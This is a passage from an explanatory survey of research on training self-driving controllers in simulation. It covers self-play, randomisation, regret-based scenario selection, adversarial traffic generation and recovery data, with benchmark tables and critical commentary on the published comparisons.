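| Traffic lights | Random timing, with all lights off in 20% of episodes |
| Driving style | Random weights on collisions, comfort, red lights and other parts of the reward |
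| Erratic drivers | Up to 5% sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake for no reason |

The random reward weights produce drivers with different habits. A driver with a low penalty for collisions takes more risks, and one with a low penalty for red lights is more likely to run them. Each copy is given its own weights and destination but not those of the others, so it has to handle drivers whose goals it can't observe.

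A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. It takes less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors and costs under $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 in all. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one controller on three driving benchmarks, each scored out of 100, without adjusting it to any of them.

| Benchmark | Best earlier system | GIGAFLOW |
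|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | 94.3 | 99.2 |

These results are impressive for a controller that has never seen a human drive, but the CARLA result shows less about new roads than the other two because the eight training maps also come from CARLA. nuPlan and Waymax use real road layouts and starting positions from recorded traffic, but simple rules control most of the other cars. The researchers also devised the overall Waymax score, though they resolved uncertainties in favour of the earlier systems when calculating it.

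In Waymax, the controller collided 187 times in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged that the controller could have avoided only five. Most of the others happened because a rule-driven car swerved into it or because the scenario began with a collision already under way.

They also report that the controller drove an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. This isn't comparable with human accident rates, because the same controller drove every car and the test conditions were easier. For that test, they removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements, gave all drivers cautious settings, and made each car appear 10 cm larger on each side than it was.

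### Hand-tuning

GIGAFLOW avoids hand-written scenarios, but its developers still had to make many choices. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned reward terms and call such tuning brittle and labour-intensive. A small amount of human driving data can replace much of this tuning, as it did in their own experiment.

Some of GIGAFLOW's ranges also depend on how the controller learns. Red lights never last more than ten seconds in training, because the learning algorithm gives less weight to distant rewards. With longer waits, the controller might have learned that running a red light was worth the penalty. The developers report that it still waits at the much longer red lights in the benchmarks.

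Once the controller had become good, rare errors in the simulator's code caused many of the remaining accidents, so the developers repeatedly trained new controllers, watched videos of the accidents and corrected the code. Many cars recorded as leaving the road had only crossed gaps in the map, some of them less than a millimetre wide.

### Trying the recipe on another map

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a real car. They used different software and trained two controllers, each about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's. On the three CARLA route sets, the controllers scored between 17 and 30, while GIGAFLOW scored between 92 and 99. On Waymax, the two controllers scored 93.6 and 96.4.

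The experiment does not show which difference mattered most, because the controllers, maps, rewards and amount of training all changed at once. The controllers sometimes stopped halfway through a tight turn, and the researchers suspect this was because the controllers had never trained on CARLA's roads.

Randomising how strongly cars responded to their controls proved essential. In every training episode, each car's steering and acceleration responded up to 10% more or less strongly than the controller intended, and the controller was not told by how much. Controllers trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. Cars in CARLA respond in a more complicated way than those in the training simulator, and no setting reproduced their exact behaviour, but this simple random error was enough to make the controllers correct their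 steering as they drove.

One of the two controllers had memory and the other used only current inputs, yet the one without memory completed more of its routes in all three CARLA sets. Memory therefore isn't always necessary when the hidden variation is small, since a driver who sees the car drifting can correct it without knowing why. The networks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. GIGAFLOW's controller has no memory either, but it receives its own car's steering and throttle response as an input, which engineers would first have to measure in a real car.

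A wide range of settings also doesn't guarantee a wide range of behaviour. Sisask and colleagues gave each driver a random penalty for leaving the road, between 0 and 1. Drivers with very low penalties left the road more often, but above 0.25 the size of the penalty made no difference, so three quarters of the range added no variety in this behaviour. The penalty for collisions had a clearer effect. Pairs of drivers whose collision penalties were both below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions.

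### From exact positions to camera images

The controllers in GIGAFLOW and the Tartu experiment receive the positions of nearby vehicles as numbers, but a real car has to work them out from its sensors. Rendering realistic camera images for billions of kilometres would take a great deal of computation. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) instead train in a simulated world made of plain boxes.

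They first train a small controller by self-play, using exact positions and randomised reward weights as in GIGAFLOW. They then use it to train a larger controller that receives only rendered images, in which cars are boxes, lanes are flat strips and traffic lights are small spheres. During this training, the larger controller drives every car and the small one provides the action it would have taken in each resulting situation, so the larger controller learns to recover from its own mistakes.

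Finally, the researchers pair real camera images with box-world images of the same scenes. They retrain the image-processing part of the network so that both images in a pair produce the same internal description, and leave the route-planning part unchanged. This method converts real images into a form the controller can already use, whereas Tobin's method varied the appearance of the simulated world until real images were just another variation.

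In HUGSIM, a simulator with photorealistic images, the self-play controller scored 38.5 on average, compared with 35.7 for the same type of network trained on human driving and 38.1 for a stronger version of that network. The lead over the stronger version is too small to mean much. Learning in a box world can therefore carry over to realistic images fairly well. In the most extreme scenarios, however, the self-play controller scored 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the ordinary human-trained network. Nobody in this study tested the controller on a road.

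### Effects that the simulator leaves out

Chen and colleagues assume that the real world is one of the environments the simulator can produce. If the simulator has no setting for an effect, widening the ranges of its other settings can't add it. For example, a van may train at every possible level of friction, but if the friction is always the same under all four wheels, it never trains with one side on ice and the other on tarmac.

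Randomising one feature of a simulator can sometimes prepare a controller for a different effect that training left out. The legged robot had never trained on snow, but it had learned to respond when its feet did not move as expected. The steering errors in the Tartu experiment similarly helped prepare a controller for driving in CARLA. GIGAFLOW's simulator does not model objects hidden behind other objects, but it shows each driver at most the 20 nearest road users and randomly removes about half the map information. Its controller coped with missing objects and wrong traffic-light states in the benchmarks based on real recordings. In these cases, the effect missing from training disturbed the controller in roughly the same way as something varied in training.

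Randomisation does not help when every simulated world shares the same flaw. The Tartu simulator penalises a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covers only the lane that enters the junction. The controller learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. Most of the others occurred because CARLA, unlike the Tartu simulator, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. The Tartu simulator randomised the timing of the lights, but this could not close the gap beside the line or change the rule.

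The behaviour of other drivers can hide the same kind of flaw. In 63 test scenes on the Tartu map, two copies of the controller approached a junction at the same time, one on the main road and one on a side road where it had to give way. They never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way instead. Hiding the give-way lines changed who yielded in only one scene. The copies had learned to avoid each other without learning the rule, which a human driver on the side road would expect to apply. Random vehicle sizes, destinations and levels of caution had not exposed this.

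GIGAFLOW's developers say they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception, so they make no claim about how well the controller would drive a real car. Sisask and colleagues consider their collision rates too high for real traffic and want to add hidden objects and detection errors to the training. Training in simulation did carry over to the real world for the robot hand, the walking robot and the drones, but these could fail repeatedly during development without endangering anyone in traffic.

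## How can training find the scenarios that a controller handles badly?

With uniform randomisation, much of the training uses scenarios from which the controller learns very little. Suppose a delivery van already handles 85% of the streets that a simulator draws at random, and another 10% are impossible because parked cars block the whole road. The van can then learn from only one episode in 20, and that share shrinks as its driving improves.

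Random sampling can also miss whole kinds of structure. A program that scatters blocks over a grid almost never produces long corridors with dead ends, so a controller trained on such grids gets hardly any practice at getting out of dead ends. Researchers have therefore developed methods that choose scenarios based on how well the controller performs, an approach called unsupervised environment design.

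### Average score, worst score and regret

Choosing the scenarios with the lowest scores does not work well, because a low score can mean either that the controller is weak or that the scenario is impossible. Regret separates the two by comparing the controller with the best achievable result:

regret(π, s) = R*(s) − R(π, s)

As before, R(π, s) is controller π's score in scenario s, and R*(s) is the best score any controller could get there. The table compares two controllers, X and Y, in three scenarios. In this simplified example, X and Y are the only controllers, so R*(s) is the higher of their two scores.

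| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of X | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Score of Y | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Best achievable score | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Regret of X | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Regret of Y | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Domain randomisation maximises the average score, so whether it selects X depends on how often A and B occur. If their shares are a and b, X has the higher average when 10a + 2b > 6a + 5b, or 4a > 3b. Domain randomisation therefore selects X if A makes up more than 43% of the A and B cases combined.

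If A and B were the only scenarios, maximising the worst score would favour Y, because Y never scores below 5. With C included, both controllers have a worst score of zero, so the rule favours neither. An adversary rewarded for lowering the controller's score would propose C every time.

Minimax regret, the rule of minimising the largest regret, selects X because its largest regret is 3 and Y's is 4. C doesn't affect the choice because no controller can do better there.

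X is not obviously the better controller, though. Minimax regret leaves out how often each scenario occurs, and it depends heavily on the scores the designers set. If X crashed in B, they might score that result −5 instead of 2. X's regret in B would then be 10, and the rule would select Y.

### An adversary and two learners

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) turned minimax regret into a training algorithm called PAIRED. In their main experiment, a controller that sees only its immediate surroundings has to find a goal in a grid. A second network, the adversary, builds the grid by placing the controller, the goal and then the obstacles one by one.

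Nobody knows the best achievable score in each new grid, so PAIRED estimates it with a rival controller that learns alongside the main one:

```
repeat:
    the adversary builds a grid
    the main controller and its rival each attempt it several times
    regret = rival's best score − main controller's average score
    adjust the adversary and the rival to raise the regret
    adjust the main controller to lower it
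```

The adversary gets no reward for a grid with no route to the goal, because both controllers score zero. Its reward is highest for grids that the rival controller can solve and the main controller cannot.

The same reward also favours the easiest of these grids. Suppose a controller scores more for reaching the goal quickly, so the rival scores 0.9 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one. If the main controller fails in both, its regret equals the rival's score, so the adversary proposes the short maze. Once the main controller can solve that maze, its regret there disappears and the adversary has to build a harder one, so the difficulty rises with the controller's ability.

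Dennis and colleagues prove that if training settles into an equilibrium in which the adversary and the rival jointly do as well as they can, the main controller follows the minimax-regret rule. They acknowledge that training several networks against each other may never settle.

They also show when minimax regret is a good rule. Suppose every success scores between 8 and 10 and every failure between 0 and 2. A controller that fails where success was possible has a regret of at least 6. A controller that succeeds wherever possible has a regret of at most 2, because its result is in the same band as the best one. If such a controller exists, minimax regret will therefore choose one that succeeds wherever possible. The argument works whenever the gap between success and failure is wider than the spread of scores within either.

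To test transfer to new scenarios, the researchers trained five controllers with each method and gave each controller ten attempts at each human-designed maze. In a maze called Labyrinth, controllers trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for those trained against a worst-case adversary and none for those trained on random grids. In a harder maze, the PAIRED controllers succeeded in only nine of 50 attempts (18%), and the others never succeeded. All the methods did well on simpler grids with unusual numbers of obstacles, so PAIRED's advantage appeared only when the test required real navigation.

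In another experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The worst-case adversary reduced the robot's reward to zero and kept it there when it could push as hard as the robot itself. PAIRED's adversary left the task solvable, and the robot then coped better with unfamiliar body weights and friction. An earlier system, POET, generated rough terrain for a simulated walker, but according to Dennis and colleagues, its developers did not test whether the walker's skills carried over to new environments.

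### Replaying and altering hard levels

PAIRED is complicated to train because its adversary is a network that also has to learn. Later methods generate levels at random and keep the useful ones. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes the two best-known examples.

Prioritised Level Replay draws random levels, lets the controller try them and estimates its regret in each. It stores the levels with the highest estimates and returns to them during training. It gives extra priority to levels the controller has not visited for a while, because their estimates may be out of date. A stricter version trains the controller only on stored levels and uses new ones only to estimate regret.

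ACCEL adds mutation by taking a stored level with high estimated regret, making a small random change such as moving a wall, and keeping the new level if its estimated regret is also high. Many small changes can together produce a level that random sampling would almost never generate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues relied on this kind of editing to move the cheese out of its usual corner.

### High regret with nothing left to learn

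Regret can remain high after the controller has learned everything it can. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with two T-shaped mazes in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. The goal is at the end of the left arm in one maze and the right arm in the other, and the controller cannot tell the mazes apart. It scores 1 for finding the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong arm.

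A controller that chooses at random scores zero on average, so its regret is 1 in both mazes, and no controller can bring its largest regret below 1. A controller that always turns left has a regret of 0 in one maze and 2 in the other.

Suppose there are also many ordinary mazes, in which finding the goal earns 0.9 and failure earns nothing. Even a controller that has never solved one has a regret of only 0.9 in those mazes. An adversary that maximises regret will therefore keep proposing the T-shaped mazes, and the controller may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

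Driving has similar cases, such as a blind bend that may hide a stationary lorry or an empty road. The two scenarios look identical until the car is in the bend. The car wastes time if it slows down for an empty road and risks a crash if it doesn't slow down for a lorry, so some regret is unavoidable. A method that prioritises scenarios with high regret could keep selecting such bends and neglect junctions where the car still has plenty to learn.

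Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in stages. After ordinary minimax-regret training, they fix the controller's behaviour in every situation it could encounter in the levels the adversary chose. They then set those levels aside and train for minimax regret on the remaining ones, repeating the process at each stage. They prove that this preserves the original limit on regret and that each stage either lowers the largest regret in the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged.

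Their algorithm, ReMiDi, did considerably better than standard methods in tests with a lot of unavoidable regret. It helps only if the controller can distinguish the remaining levels from the earlier ones by what it observes. In principle, the algorithm also continues until an adversary has chosen every level, which isn't feasible for a large set. The researchers describe it as a proof of concept.

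### Are the estimates measuring regret?

A more practical problem is that replay methods only estimate regret. One common estimate is the controller's best score so far in a level minus the score predicted by a second network, called the value network. Another is the average amount by which results exceed the prediction, ignoring moments when they fall short.

Rutherford and colleagues tested both estimates in a simulator where a wheeled robot uses laser distance readings to reach a goal. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0% to 100%. The first estimate tended to be slightly higher in levels that the robot solved more often, although regret should be lower in those levels. The second was only weakly related to whether the robot had something to learn, and it gave high priority to many levels the robot had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the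 value network forecasts poorly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

They propose a simpler measure. If the robot solves a level in a share p of its attempts, then

learnability = p × (1 − p)

Each level can be scored as p(1 − p), where p is the robot's success rate on that level. The score is zero for levels the robot always or never solves, 0.09 for a level it solves 90% of the time, and largest, at 0.25, for a level it solves half the time. The idea is that p measures how often the robot has a success to learn from, and 1 − p measures how much it can still improve.

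One method typically tries the current controller on 5,000 random levels and stores the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half the training levels then come from this store, and the other half are new random levels. After 50 rounds of training, the method builds a new store. The extra trials are practical only if the simulator is fast.

The researchers tested each controller on 10,000 random solvable levels and selected those on which it did worst. They then retested it on these levels and counted only the new attempts, because some levels would have looked difficult through bad luck alone. With one robot, all the methods had similar average success over the whole set, but the new method did better on the worst levels. With several robots, the new method clearly beat uniform randomisation, but the replay and mutation methods did not.

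Regret itself worked well in the experiment. When the researchers gave the algorithm only solvable levels and ranked them by failure rate, which is close to true regret, the algorithm performed as well as the learnability method. But this approach requires knowing whether each level is solvable, and that is much harder to determine for traffic than for a maze, where it is easy.

Learnability has limitations too. A level that the robot could solve but never has scores zero, like an impossible one, so the method cannot prioritise it until practice on other levels leads to a first success. A controller that guesses in the T-shaped mazes succeeds half the time, so these mazes get the highest possible learnability although there is nothing to learn. The measure also applies only to tasks that end in clear success or failure.

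### Making other drivers adversarial

In traffic, it is often most useful to vary what other road users do. Closed-loop adversarial training (CAT), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with recorded traffic scenes. A traffic model generates several paths that another car might have taken, and the program selects one that is likely to hit the controller's car, based on how that car has recently driven. The controller trains in the altered scene, and the program then selects new paths that are likely to cause collisions with the improved controller.

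CAT's attacker searches only for collisions. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) argues that this misses other failures, such as stalling at a junction or swerving off the road. Its method, ADV-0, instead rewards the attacker for lowering the controller's overall score, which covers progress and comfort as well as safety.

An attacker with complete freedom would drive straight at the car, so ADV-0 ties it to a model of ordinary traffic. Ideally, the attacker would choose each path with a probability proportional to

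(probability of the path in ordinary traffic) × exp(−J / τ)

where J is the controller's score against that path and τ sets how aggressive the attacker is. Suppose τ is 1 and an abrupt cut-in has a 1% chance in ordinary traffic but lowers the score by 5 points compared with the usual path. Its weight is 0.01 × e⁵, or about 1.5, against 0.99 for the usual path, so the attacker would cut in about 60% of the time. A path that the traffic model considers impossible keeps a probability of zero.

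With a very small τ, the attacker always picks the most damaging candidate. This made the final controller worse, probably because the attacks overwhelmed it early in training. With a large τ, the attacks became little better than random traffic.

Simulating every candidate path would take too long, so ADV-0 estimates each path's score by comparing it with paths the controller has recently driven. As the controller improves, fewer of the traffic model's paths cause trouble. ADV-0 therefore also trains the traffic model to make the more damaging of two paths more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

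The paper also derives a lower limit on how well the controller will do in real traffic:

real score ≥ score against the attacker − (√2 γ V / (1 − γ)) × √K

Here V is the highest possible value of future reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and K measures how far the attacker has moved from ordinary traffic. With a typical γ of 0.99, the factor in front of √K is 140 times V. If K is above about 0.00005, the formula subtracts more than V and so guarantees nothing. The formula also assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model, which may not be true in the rare situations that matter most.

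*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a general vision-language model as the attacker. A set of rules selects the nearest car and a dangerous manoeuvre that suits its position, such as sudden braking or cutting in. The model receives a description of the scene from above and edits the car's expected path to carry out the manoeuvre. Asking it to write a path from scratch gave less challenging results. A program then smooths the edited path and drives the car along it with a conventional controller. This ensures that a real car could follow the path, but it doesn't measure how likely a human driver would be to behave that way.

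### Does the controller overfit to its attacker?

A controller that trains against one attacker might learn that attacker's behaviour patterns instead of how to drive defensively. The best available test is to train controllers against several attackers and then try each controller against all of them. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* does this with six reinforcement-learning algorithms and five training runs of each. The table shows the average percentage of test scenes in which the controller crashed. None of these controllers trained against SAGE, another attack method.

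| Traffic in the test | Trained on ordinary recordings | Trained against a simple rule-based attacker | Trained against CAT | Trained against ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings | 20.9 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 15.9 |
| Rule-based attacker | 31.0 | 27.9 | 26.1 | 21.7 |
| CAT | 36.8 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| SAGE | 33.9 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 26.3 |
| ADV-0 | 37.4 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 28.9 |

The averages do not show severe overfitting to the attacker, which would make each controller do unusually well against the attacker it trained against. Controllers trained against the rule-based attacker crashed more often under its attacks than those trained against CAT, and under CAT's attacks the two were level. The table therefore gives little support for the paper's claim that other methods often do well against their own attacks and worse against unfamiliar ones.

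Training against ADV-0 gave the lowest crash rate in every row, including the SAGE row. However, all the attackers altered scenes from the same Waymo recordings in the same simulator, so the test covers new behaviour by other drivers but not new kinds of road.

The researchers also tested the controllers on unusually dangerous recordings kept out of training, measuring how many seconds were left before impact if nobody changed course. When the other cars could react, the minimum averaged 1.0 seconds for controllers trained against ADV-0, 0.8 for those trained against CAT and 0.6 for those trained on ordinary recordings. The benefit therefore extends to dangerous situations that no attacker generated, although the difference between ADV-0 and CAT is about the size of the variation between runs.

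The VILTA experiment is more concerning. Chen and colleagues trained controllers in one simulated town and tested them there and in two others. They compared VILTA with CAT and with VLM-RL, which uses a vision-language model to reward good driving rather than to attack the controller. The table gives the percentage of drives with a crash.

| Town | Traffic | VLM-RL | CAT | VILTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
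| Town01 (new) | Dangerous | 37 | 50 | 13 |
| | Ordinary | 20 | 33 | 13 |
| Town02 (training town) | Dangerous | 57 | 73 | 50 |
| | Ordinary | 23 | 30 | 27 |
| Town03 (new) | Dangerous | 50 | 47 | 40 |
| | Ordinary | 33 | 23 | 23 |

In two of the three towns, controllers trained against CAT crashed more often than those trained without an attacker. They may have adapted to the wrong attacks, or CAT may have worked badly here because it was designed for recorded scenes in a different simulator. The figures come from only three training runs per method, and some vary by 15 points between runs.

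The researchers tested VILTA's controllers on unfamiliar roads in the two new towns, but in the dangerous tests they chose the risky car and its manoeuvre in the same way as in training. This gives VILTA an advantage over both competitors.

### What happens to ordinary driving?

In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) warn that unrestricted adversarial training can make a planner too cautious in normal traffic. Similarly, a driver who expects every car to swerve will be slow and may brake for no reason.

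The ADV-0 experiment found no such loss. In ordinary recorded traffic, its controllers crashed less often than those trained only on such traffic, and they completed 74% of the route on average, compared with 69%. They still drove poorly in ordinary traffic, so they may have learned basic skills from the dangerous scenes that they had lacked. Using ADV-0 to adjust two existing planners that had learned from human driving reduced crashes by about a quarter but made the planners somewhat less efficient.

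VILTA's training alternates between dangerous and ordinary traffic. In ordinary traffic, its controllers crashed least often in Town01 and no more often than CAT's elsewhere, but they did less well on other measures. In Town03, VILTA's and CAT's controllers crashed in the same share of drives, but VILTA's had 11 collisions per kilometre and CAT's had 0.75. Part of the difference may come from crashes soon after the start of a drive, which produce a very high rate per kilometre.

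Nie and colleagues design the training objective to protect ordinary driving. Their planner contains a model that predicts what other road users will do. They train a copy of this model to attack, limiting the number of attacking cars in each scene, and then freeze the copy. To judge each attacker's contribution, they replay the scene with that car behaving normally and measure how much the planner's score recovers.

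The planner then trains against the frozen attackers with two restrictions. It pays a penalty for drifting too far from the original planner, and the training gives most weight to attacks with a high value of

relative regret = original planner's score − new planner's score

If a crash is unavoidable, both planners score badly and the scene gets little extra weight. This makes the measure safer than selecting scenes by low score alone, which would also pick out crashes that no driver could avoid. But it is narrower than true regret, because it also gives little weight to scenes that a better driver could have handled but neither planner can. The researchers report competitive results in both ordinary and unusual traffic. They use only one round of attack and defence, which keeps training stable but does not address any weaknesses the new planner develops.

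### Choosing scenarios that teach something

*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tries to diagnose a controller's mistakes before creating new scenarios, because two collisions with the same score can have quite different causes. One car may detect an oncoming vehicle too late, while another detects it in time but fails to settle on a direction.

Their program records which parts of the image influence the steering, how uncertain the controller is, and how abruptly its commands change. A vision-language model uses this record to describe the failure, and a language model writes a scenario that provokes the same failure. In a scene with a wrong-way driver, for example, the original controller barely reacted until the last moment and then braked fully. After retraining, it released the throttle and braked earlier.

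SPHINX accepts a scenario only if it runs in the simulator, obeys physics and follows traffic rules. The traffic-rule check is meant to exclude crashes that no driver could avoid. As worded in the paper, it also requires other cars to travel in the right direction, and it is unclear how this fits with the wrong-way drivers in the tests.

The researchers retrained four driving systems and measured their success in five kinds of dangerous scene. Before retraining, the systems succeeded in 22% to 37% of scenes on average. After retraining with SPHINX they succeeded in 86% to 93%, compared with 58% to 70% for LLM-Attacker, the better of two competing methods. However, the test set combined scenarios from SPHINX and both competing methods, and the researchers do not break down the results by source, so part of the gain could come from familiarity with SPHINX's style of scenario. They also do not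 report how the retrained systems handle ordinary traffic.

Ye and colleagues train controllers on different mixes of scenarios and keep the mixes that produce the best drivers, without using measures such as regret, risk or difficulty. A mix specifies features such as traffic density, speed and the distance between cars. In each of 12 generations, ten controllers train for 25,000 steps on ten different mixes and are then tested on separate scenes. The method combines the best mixes and changes them at random to form the next generation, which also inherits the trained controllers. A filter rejects or corrects mixes that break physical laws, make the task impossible or fall outside the intended driving conditions.

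In the successful mixes, fast, dense traffic was most useful in the middle of training, followed by quieter roads with complicated edges and finally by slow, well-spaced traffic. The mixes therefore did not become steadily harder. Ye and colleagues turned this pattern into a fixed six-stage schedule and used it to train five new controllers from scratch. All the methods in the table used the same 400 Waymo recordings as their source and trained for up to 300,000 steps.

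| Training scenarios | Success on Waymo scenes (%) | Success on nuScenes scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings | 79.6 | 65.5 |
| Easy to difficult | 81.0 | 66.5 |
| CAT | 81.6 | 66.5 |
| Six-stage schedule | 85.4 | 69.2 |

The nuScenes recordings come from a different source than the training scenes, but the test is not fully independent, because the successful mixes were selected partly using other nuScenes scenes. The schedule's lead on this test is also no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Finding the schedule took 3 million training steps, ten times as many as a single run, and the other methods had no comparable search.

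CAT improved on ordinary recordings by only one or two points in this experiment. It helped more in the ADV-0 experiment but made results worse in most of the VILTA tests. In all three experiments, the researchers testing CAT were proposing a rival method. The VILTA experiment also used the CARLA simulator, while the other two used MetaDrive. The published comparisons therefore do not establish how much adversarial traffic helps in general.

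## How can recorded driving be turned into situations that were never recorded?

Recordings of good driving contain few recoveries and even fewer crashes, because careful drivers seldom need to recover and usually brake in time when something dangerous happens. A controller trained on these recordings therefore gets almost no examples of what happens when the driver doesn't brake.

Engineers can turn a recording into a new situation by moving the car, giving other drivers new paths or generating entirely new images. They could also stage the situation in a simulator built from scratch, but they would lose the real streets, traffic and camera images that make recordings valuable.

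### How small errors build up

A short calculation shows why, as mentioned earlier, the total error in imitation learning can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Suppose the controller chooses wrongly with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations like those in its recordings. Assume the worst about what follows, so that after one mistake it is lost and every later step is wrong too. In a drive of T steps, a first mistake at step t then spoils all T − t + 1 remaining steps, including that one. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε, so

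expected wrong steps ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

If a driving system makes ten decisions a second and one in 10,000 is a mistake, a ten-second drive has 100 steps and a limit of about 0.5 wrong steps. A drive ten times as long has 1,000 steps and a limit of about 50 wrong steps, which is 100 times as high.

If the controller can always get back to familiar situations within 20 steps, each mistake leads to at most 20 wrong steps. The limit then becomes 20εT, which is 0.2 wrong steps for the short drive and 2 for the long one. Without learning to recover, the controller would have to make 25 times fewer mistakes to bring the limit for the long drive down from 50 to 2. Mistakes on real roads have less severe effects than in this worst case, but the calculation explains why researchers have put so much effort into teaching recoveries.

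### Asking the expert and moving the car

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a direct remedy in 2011, which they called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation):

```
train a controller on the expert's recordings
repeat:
    let the controller drive, and record the situations it gets into
    ask the expert what they would have done in each of them
    add these answers to the training data
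    retrain the controller on everything collected so far
```

The missing situations now come from the controller's own mistakes. Ross and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds of DAgger, the expected error grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T, provided that the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake and that one controller can match the expert's answers in all the collected situations. In a kart-racing game, extra recordings of the expert did not stop the kart from falling off the track, but after 15 rounds of DAgger it no longer fell off.

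Using DAgger on a public road would mean letting a half-trained controller steer the car into dangerous situations while a person, whose own steering has no effect, indicates what they would have done. DAgger works better in a simulator, especially if a program can act as the expert, as the smaller controller did for Rowe and colleagues.

ChauffeurNet, which Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale of Waymo presented in 2018, avoids both the dangerous driving and the extra questions. It takes a stretch of recorded driving, keeps the start and end fixed, and in the middle shifts the car by up to half a metre and turns it slightly. A smooth curve through the shifted point shows the controller how to return to the original path. Some altered paths leave the road or hit another car, and penalties during training teach the controller to avoid both. The researchers reported that plain imitation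 was not good enough even with 30 million examples.

ChauffeurNet's controller received a simple drawing of the scene from above, so moving the car only meant redrawing the picture. A controller that uses camera images needs images from positions where no camera has been. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) produces them with neural rendering, which uses a network or similar learned model of the scene. The method alters the car's path in existing recordings, renders what its cameras would have seen and lets the surrounding traffic react. No human drove from these new positions, so a program works out what an expert would have done. Planners then train on the real and rendered scenes together.

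Across several planners, this raised the extended version of the NAVSIM score by up to 8.6 points on a difficult set of test scenes and by up to 2.9 on the standard set. The planners also kept improving as Tian and colleagues added rendered scenes without adding any real ones, whereas collecting more ordinary driving brings diminishing returns. However, the planners learn their recoveries from a program, so any flaws in how that program drives also enter the training data.

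### Rebuilding the scenes where a controller fails

Shifting the car at random creates many situations that the controller already handles. *World Engine* (2026) describes a method that starts from the controller's failures instead.

The researchers first trained a planner by imitation on about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded drives. The planner then proposed a path for each scene, and a simple simulator checked whether the path would hit a recorded road user or leave the road. The path failed this check in 5,340 scenes, about one in ten.

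They rebuilt the scenes in three dimensions with Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a huge number of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs and adjusts them until pictures of the blobs match the camera recordings. The program can then show the street from a new position. It can also move or remove vehicles, because each has its own blobs, separate from the background. The planner can therefore drive through the scene, with the images changing in response to its actions.

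Next, a second network varied the traffic. Trained on recordings, it produced plausible paths for all the road users in a scene at once, and the researchers could set each one's destination. Sometimes they moved the original destinations by up to a metre. At other times they gave a nearby road user almost the same destination as the planner's car, which tends to produce a cut-in. This is a simple form of the adversarial traffic described in the previous section. The program discarded variants in which vehicles left the road or started in an unavoidable collision.

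Finally, the planner trained by reinforcement learning on the new scenes, mainly on moments when it failed or nearly failed. Its reward was

reward = C × D × (5 × progress + 5 × time margin + 2 × comfort) / 12

Here C is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits something stationary once, and 1 otherwise. D is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 otherwise. The time margin is 1 if the car would stay clear of everyone for at least a second at current speeds. A car that drives comfortably and safely and makes 80% of the possible progress scores 11/12, or 0.92. A car that runs off the road scores 0, however far it gets. A car that stands still in a safe place scores 7/12, or 0.58, so an overly cautious car can still score fairly well.

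To preserve the planner's ability to drive normally, the researchers mixed in ordinary recordings and penalised large deviations from its original behaviour, much as Cornelisse and colleagues did with their anchor.

### Results in 288 rare scenes

The test used 288 four-second scenes from a separate part of nuPlan. Simple rules controlled the other cars, which could slow down or speed up in response to the planner. A scene counted as a success if the car neither crashed nor left the road. The closed-loop score combines safety, progress and comfort in nearly the same way as the reward. The last two columns give open-loop scores. All the numbers except the success rate are on a scale of 0 to 100.

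| Further training | Success (%) | Progress | Closed-loop score | Open-loop, rare scenes | Open-loop, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 | 47.1 | 85.6 |
| Imitation on rare recordings | 74.5 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 87.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on ordinary recordings | 69.6 | 51.0 | 60.2 | 49.4 | 87.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on rare recordings | 73.4 | 51.9 | 62.8 | 59.2 | 88.5 |
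| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2 | 32.5 | 63.2 | 62.7 | 82.6 |
| Interactive rare scenes, without the traffic network | 78.0 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 61.9 | 88.5 |
| Interactive rare scenes, with the traffic network | 88.9 | 47.7 | 70.1 | 59.8 | 89.0 |

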